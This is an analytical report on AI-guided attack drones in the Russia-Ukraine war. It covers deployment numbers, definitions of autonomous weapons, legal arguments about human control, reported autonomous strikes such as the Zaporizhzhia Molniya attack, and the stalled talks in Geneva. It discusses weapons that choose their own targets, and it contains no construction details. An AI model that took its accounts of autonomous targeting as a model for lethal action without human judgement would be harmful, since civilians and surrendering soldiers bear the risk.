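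By the end of 2025 NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules to frontline units, and X-Drone, another Ukrainian company, had delivered more than 30,000 AI-enhanced weapons. DroneXL added these figures together and described over 80,000 weapons as deployed, but both figures count deliveries, and some of the delivered units are probably still in storage. X-Drone's products also include software for long-range attacks on ships and fuel tanks. The total leaves out The Fourth Law and every smaller maker.

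The Fourth Law has made deals with large drone manufacturers so that drones reach units with its modules already installed. Under the Vyriy agreement of September 2025, a factory began building TFL-1 into one of the most widely used FPV models, so units no longer had to fit it themselves. TAF Industries followed in July 2026 with the Kolibri 10 Advance, which units can order through state procurement or buy with e-points. In its report on the TAF deal, DroneXL cited the news site The Defender as reporting that Ukrainian factories were producing tens of thousands of drones with The Fourth Law's modules every month.

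If that is right, one supplier's monthly volume in 2026 exceeded all official purchases in 2024. Ukraine produced an average of about 165,000 drones a month in 2024, so 30,000 guided drones would be 18% of that monthly output. Their share of 2026 production would be smaller if total output has grown.

Product counts are a weaker measure of scale. In August 2026 more than 200 companies were developing or making drones with AI, and Brave1's online market listed 46 such products, according to ForUA's *ШІ почав контролювати безпілотники на полі бою* (2026). The armed forces were using more than 70 systems with AI and machine vision. A deputy minister had counted "several dozen" in 2024, which is not much lower, although production grew greatly in between.

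### Azhnyuk's forecast

When Azhnyuk announced the Vyriy deal in September 2025, he predicted that most drones at the front would have similar autonomy within six to nine months, or between March and June 2026. On 12 June, Hunder (2026) described drones as "still mostly flown by pilots" in *Ukraine’s defence AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*.

That does not quite refute the forecast, because a pilot also flies a drone with terminal guidance for most of its journey. But other evidence also counts against it. After 18 months of visits to makers and frontline units, The New York Times found that drones under full human control were still "far more abundant" than semi-autonomous ones at the end of 2025. In *Enter the killer robots* (May 2026), Kramer called the use of AI in Ukrainian weapons "still in its infancy" and most helpful in recognising targets.

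The Defence Ministry's statements from August and September 2026 also make it unlikely that most frontline drones carry a module. The ministry described machine vision and AI on every frontline drone as a strategic goal, and said guidance still needed to be scaled up. Meanwhile, the National Guard had moved mostly to fibre-optic drones, which need a module less. Nobody has published the share of frontline drones that carry one, but Azhnyuk's forecast was almost certainly too early.

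### Russian terminal guidance

Russia began using machine vision on its Lancet-3 attack drone in the second half of 2023, before Ukraine had shown comparable drones, and had similar problems. According to the Institute for the Study of War, footage published in January 2024 showed a Lancet-3 locking onto an armoured vehicle, then turning away at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. Other footage showed Lancets striking artillery and rocket launchers.

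In May 2025 Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that they said could finish a strike on its own once an operator had chosen the target. In June the institute concluded that neither side had yet used AI drones at scale. Both had put more effort into fibre-optic drones, which were simpler to make and already worked. Conflict Armament Research, a private group that traces weapons, has since examined downed Russian drones and found that Russia is also adopting AI-enhanced weapons.

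## Human control, the law and drones that choose their own targets

A pilot who locks a drone onto a truck has chosen what it will hit, even if software flies the last few hundred metres. Most official definitions of an autonomous weapon system depend on whether a person or software chooses the target, not on which of them steers at the end.

### How the definitions treat a locked drone

The best-known definition of an autonomous weapon comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). It still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon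 attacks only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

The directive governs American forces and doesn't bind Ukraine, but its test is easy to apply to Ukrainian drones. With a module such as TFL-1, the pilot picks a truck and the software follows it, so the drone counts as semi-autonomous. That remains true if the radio link fails, because the drone doesn't select a new target. The 2012 version of the directive put fire-and-forget homing missiles in the same category.

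The directive covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch (2023) noted. The US Department of Defense requires that both let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats said in 2016 that this phrase was deliberately vague, because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates. The policy does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which discussed the 2012 version and said the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in it. The definitions above come from the 2023 version, which a White House memorandum in 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update within 90 days.

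The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, also reserves the term "autonomous weapon" for weapons that select their own targets, but it wants stricter rules for them. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. This would rule out targets such as a bus that has carried soldiers, which may be back in civilian use by the time a weapon finds it. Neither rule would stop a pilot from locking onto a soldier or a bus; the ordinary law of war governs that decision.

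That law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, divides this duty into four tasks in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). The attacker has to gather information, judge how reliable it is, decide whether that sort of target is lawful, and confirm that this particular object is the one to attack. A person who selects the target can finish all four before the weapon starts operating on its own. If software selects the target, a commander can decide in advance that rocket launchers are lawful targets, but only the machine can check that the object in front of it is a rocket launcher.

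A pilot using a guidance module has the last chance to make that check when locking onto the target. Locking on from farther away therefore has a legal drawback as well as a tactical benefit. A truck that is ten pixels wide at a kilometre may be clear enough for a tracker to follow but too small for the pilot to tell whose it is.

### Software that moves the marker, proposes a target or hunts

Some modules do slightly more than follow a marked target. The one that the pilot Mex used adjusts a roughly placed marker, which may amount to choosing the target when vehicles are close together. Under the American category of a "specific target group", a pilot who means to attack a military column has selected the whole column, so a drone that shifts from one truck to the next is still attacking what the pilot chose. If it shifted onto a passing civilian van, it would be attacking something the pilot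 hadn't chosen. That would be a failure of a semi-autonomous weapon, but it wouldn't make the drone an autonomous weapon, because nobody assigned target selection to the software.

A module that proposes targets, as ZIR's does when it detects vehicles before the lock, also counts as semi-autonomous if a person approves each target. Just Security describes a similar arrangement for the American Altius drone, which could carry out a whole attack alone. According to a 2023 interview with the maker's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision. But a pilot with a few seconds, a poor picture and a box labelled "tank" may simply accept the label, which meets the definition of semi-autonomous while adding little human judgement.

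X-Drone has said that its drones could hunt for targets on their own if communications fail. A drone with that function enabled would meet the American definition of an autonomous weapon system, even if a pilot flew most of its missions from start to finish. Just Security reads the definition as covering weapons that are both able and authorised to choose targets. On that reading, a crew could argue that its drone was semi-autonomous only if they had switched the function off, because launching with it on would authorise the search in advance. X-Drone was describing what its drones could do, not reporting an attack.

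If jamming cuts a TFL-1 drone's link before it locks onto a target, the drone has nothing to attack, but the same loss would make an X-Drone weapon start searching for a target, and its crew could no longer check what it found.

A crew might say that it had chosen the target group before launch. That claim was plausible in Operation Spiderweb, the attack on Russian air bases. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and onboard software could prioritise targets and keep the drones flying without a signal. Aircraft parked on an airfield are easy to define as a group. Just Security gives a harder example, a swarm of drones sent against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the original order allows the drones to hunt them one by one. An order to attack any armoured vehicle in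 the area would probably be too broad to define a specific group.

### When nobody can call off the strike

The main objection to terminal guidance is that circumstances may change after the drone locks onto its target. Once the link is lost, the drone will continue even if civilians approach a targeted truck or soldiers beside it raise their hands. The law of war forbids attacks on people who have surrendered or whose wounds have put them out of the fight. It also requires an attacker to cancel a strike once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that civilian losses would be excessive. A crew that has lost its video feed will not see such changes unless a second drone is filming, and even then it may be unable to stop the strike.

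Defenders of the modules reply that armies have always used weapons they can't recall. A shell fired at a target 20 kilometres away spends about a minute in the air, usually longer than a locked drone flies without supervision, and the gun crew may never have seen the target. The American Javelin anti-tank missile is a closer match, because the gunner locks onto an image of a vehicle and the missile follows it without further help. Nobody regards either weapon as unlawful just because the crew can't call it back. A drone also carries much less explosive than a large artillery shell, and its pilot has usually seen the target shortly before impact.

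The comparison with shells is weaker when the target moves, because a locked drone follows it. If a truck turns into a crowded street, a shell lands on the road the truck has left, but the drone goes after it into the street. The drone's tracker can also switch to a different object. Missiles have both problems, but a Javelin covers a kilometre in a few seconds, while a drone at 80 kilometres an hour takes 45, so the scene has more time to change.

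Few armies would fire an expensive guided missile at two men in a trench, but a drone costing about $450 is cheap enough for that. Terminal guidance therefore extends fire-and-forget attacks to individual soldiers, who, unlike a tank, can surrender or fall wounded. The comparison with older weapons is persuasive for an armoured vehicle on an empty road, but much less so for people on foot or any vehicle in a town.

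The jammer, not the module, takes away the pilot's control, but most jammed drones would miss without the module. The module lets the attack continue with nobody supervising it, and the crew knows at launch that this may happen. The pilot of a fibre-optic drone can turn it away until the end, so an army that cares about being able to abort has a good reason to prefer this type where the cable can reach and isn't likely to snag.

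Software could be a partial substitute if it broke off an attack when the scene changed. Sari considers having weapons that select their own targets disengage whenever an attack would require a legal judgement beyond their abilities. He points out that they would then have to disengage whenever a strike might harm civilians or their property, which would make them much less useful. A drone locked onto a target would face the same trade-off, and it would have to use a cheap camera to recognise a person raising his hands while it was diving.

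### Asaro's objection and the argument from survival

Peter Asaro, a philosopher at The New School in New York, argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that people have a duty not to give machines the authority to start using lethal force unless a human has judged, in each case, that the force is legitimate. On this view, killing someone lawfully requires a person to weigh the reasons for it. A machine that matches an image to a stored category does not do this, so making it more accurate would not remove his objection.

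An ordinary locked drone mostly passes Asaro's test, because a pilot has made that judgement about a particular target within the last minute or two before impact, though the situation may change during that time. X-Drone's fallback would fail the test outright, as would any drone that a crew sends to attack whatever it finds in a zone.

Ukrainian officials respond that their country needs AI to survive. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Defence Ministry's AI centre, told AP in April 2026 that AI was "not only a competitive advantage. It's about our survival." Russia has more people and resources, and Tsvok said AI was helping Ukraine to hold territory while reducing the risk to its own soldiers. This is a strong argument for terminal guidance, which can complete an attack despite jamming and still leaves the choice of target to a person. It is a weaker argument for drones that choose their own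 targets, because Ukraine can get part of the benefit without them. The case for those drones is stronger where jamming cuts the link before a pilot can find a target, since only a drone that searches for itself could then attack.

Asaro's claim is about a duty, so evidence that a weapon saves Ukrainian lives doesn't refute it. But a government that believes its country may not survive is unlikely to put that duty first, particularly if its enemy doesn't.

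### Ukraine's rule and the tests in Crimea

Ukraine's stated rule is that a human stays in the loop on combat decisions, including the decision to strike. Hunder reported this in June 2026 and also quoted Tsvok on the difficulty of keeping the rule. Tsvok said that AI systems could eventually outrun people and that a human presence would then slow decisions down. He asked how people would keep up with the decisions that autonomous systems propose. He didn't announce a change of policy, and in April he had told AP that the aim was "not about reaching 100% autonomy".

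Mykhailo Fedorov's account is harder to reconcile with the rule. He said that Ukrainian forces in Russian-occupied Crimea are testing AI systems that select targets independently, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The New York Times. Fedorov was defence minister when Hunder's article appeared on 12 June. Meduza, writing after the Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July, calls him the former minister and doesn't make clear whether he was still in office when he described the tests. Even if he had left by then, he would have known about the programme from his time as minister.

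Meduza adds that nobody had reported deaths from "those attacks", a phrase that suggests the tests involve real strikes. If software picks the target in a real strike, the only human decision is to launch the drone. Either the tests are an exception to Ukraine's rule or the rule is less strict than it sounds. The rule probably describes how Ukrainian crews normally fight and does not set a firm limit on what the armed forces may try.

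### Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia

Ukraine may have broken that rule well before the Crimean tests. In June 2026 New Scientist reported a supplier's claim that ten autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers in a test near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier. There was no video of the attack, so there is no way to tell whether the drones chose the soldiers, whether a person had marked them first, or how many died. The supplier also had an interest in showing that its product worked.

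Soldiers are difficult to recognise without advanced optics, which is another reason for caution about whether the attack happened. It is still possible, because a drone can attack a human shape without knowing whether the person is a soldier. If this is what happened, the test was an example of what the ICRC wants to ban. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers.

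The evidence for the Zaporizhzhia case is much better. On 6 July 2026 Russian Molniya drones attacked a petrol station in the city and killed a 19-year-old university student and two men, aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators examined the wreckage and concluded that software had guided the attack from start to finish. They told The New York Times that the drone that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator.

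The drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars each. Ukrainian officials said the one in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was not encrypted, so experts could see the terrain images it used to stay on course. They also said its code showed which kinds of object it had been trained to recognise and attack. By their account, a person programs a drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, and the software picks a target, such as a propane tank, as the drone arrives.

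All of this comes from one side in the war. The newspaper's reporters saw and photographed the modules in two other drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Still, several separate findings support the same conclusion. A missing antenna is good evidence that no pilot locked a target by radio during the approach, but on its own it would also fit a drone flying to stored coordinates. The code is therefore the most important finding, because it is evidence that the software was searching for something.

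The published evidence doesn't settle whether this makes the Molniya an autonomous weapon, despite the phrase "fully autonomous". If Russian operators chose that petrol station and the software only chose which part of it to hit, people had selected the target, and the software did roughly what a pilot does when steering a drone towards a tank's weak side. If they gave the drone an area and a list of object types, the software selected the target. The reported target recognition makes the second case more likely. In either case, the people who sent an armed drone to a place where civilians buy fuel are responsible for doing so.

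### Earlier claims about Libya and the V2U

Neither attack can safely be called the first by a weapon that chose its own target. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described attacks in Libya by the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone, on supply convoys and retreating fighters. The drones attacked without a data connection to their operators, which led some analysts to call them fully autonomous. STM, the manufacturer, disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out precision strikes. The missing connection is weak evidence that the drones chose their own targets, because a drone whose pilot has already locked a target also attacks without one.

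Russia's V2U drone, deployed in February 2025, is a stronger candidate for a drone that chooses its own targets. Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition, meaning a drone that circles until it finds something to attack. It can reportedly find, select and strike a target without an operator. This account comes from Russia's enemy, and it describes the drone's abilities without identifying a death that resulted from the drone's own choice of target.

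Much older weapons also meet the American definition. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, circles over an area, compares radar signals with a stored library and dives on a match. Zaporizhzhia is the best-documented case so far in which investigators attribute deaths to an AI drone that selected its own target. If the Bakhmut claim is true, the test there took place about two years earlier.

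### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed rules for weapons that choose their own targets for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts does this work and decides by consensus, so any member can block a text. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly called on the treaty's members to complete the group's draft elements "with a view to future negotiations".

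The *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still meets this definition if a person only sets the parameters of its target. The draft calls for governments to limit the types of target and the duration and area of an attack. It also calls for them to ensure that such weapons can be switched off in time "and/or" can destroy or disable themselves.

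The experts' draft became weaker before they finished. On 3 September 2026 their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said he had removed a paragraph because some delegations would not accept the word "shall", according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria regretted the removal and said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things. The ICRC had already complained in August that the draft did not ban weapons that target people and no longer restricted targets to objects that are military by nature.

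The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, after stopping the clock so that the meeting could run late. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of countries at 128. Before the adoption, in den Bosch stated for the record how the group understood the definition, according to an unofficial United Nations transcript. He said the definition depends on what a system can do, not on the purpose its makers had in mind. A "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a class of targets and the weapon selects which ones to attack, the definition covers it.

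On that reading, the text doesn't cover ordinary terminal guidance. Sari reached the same conclusion about the June draft, which excluded weapons that attack a target a person has already selected. The text probably wouldn't cover a module that proposes targets either, provided the module can't attack without a pilot's approval. It would cover X-Drone's fallback, and also the Zaporizhzhia drone if its operators supplied only an area and a list of object types. Because the text emphasizes capability, a government could argue that it covers a drone with a hunting mode even when the pilot locks the target by hand.

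The measures on switching off a weapon would therefore not cover most of the drones to which the main objection applies. Even for weapons that meet the definition, the December wording would let a government choose a self-destruct mechanism instead of a way for the crew to call off the attack.

The group's report, which was not a treaty, recommended that the CCW's review conference endorse the elements and decide how the work should continue. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Russia said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each government should choose its own forms of human control. Austria replied that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would solve nothing, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

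The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority at first supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. American and Russian objections weakened the proposal during the week. In the early hours of Saturday 21 November, Russia still refused to accept the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The members dropped both and agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they left open. Løvold, who favours binding rules, concluded that governments serious about a treaty would have to pursue it elsewhere.
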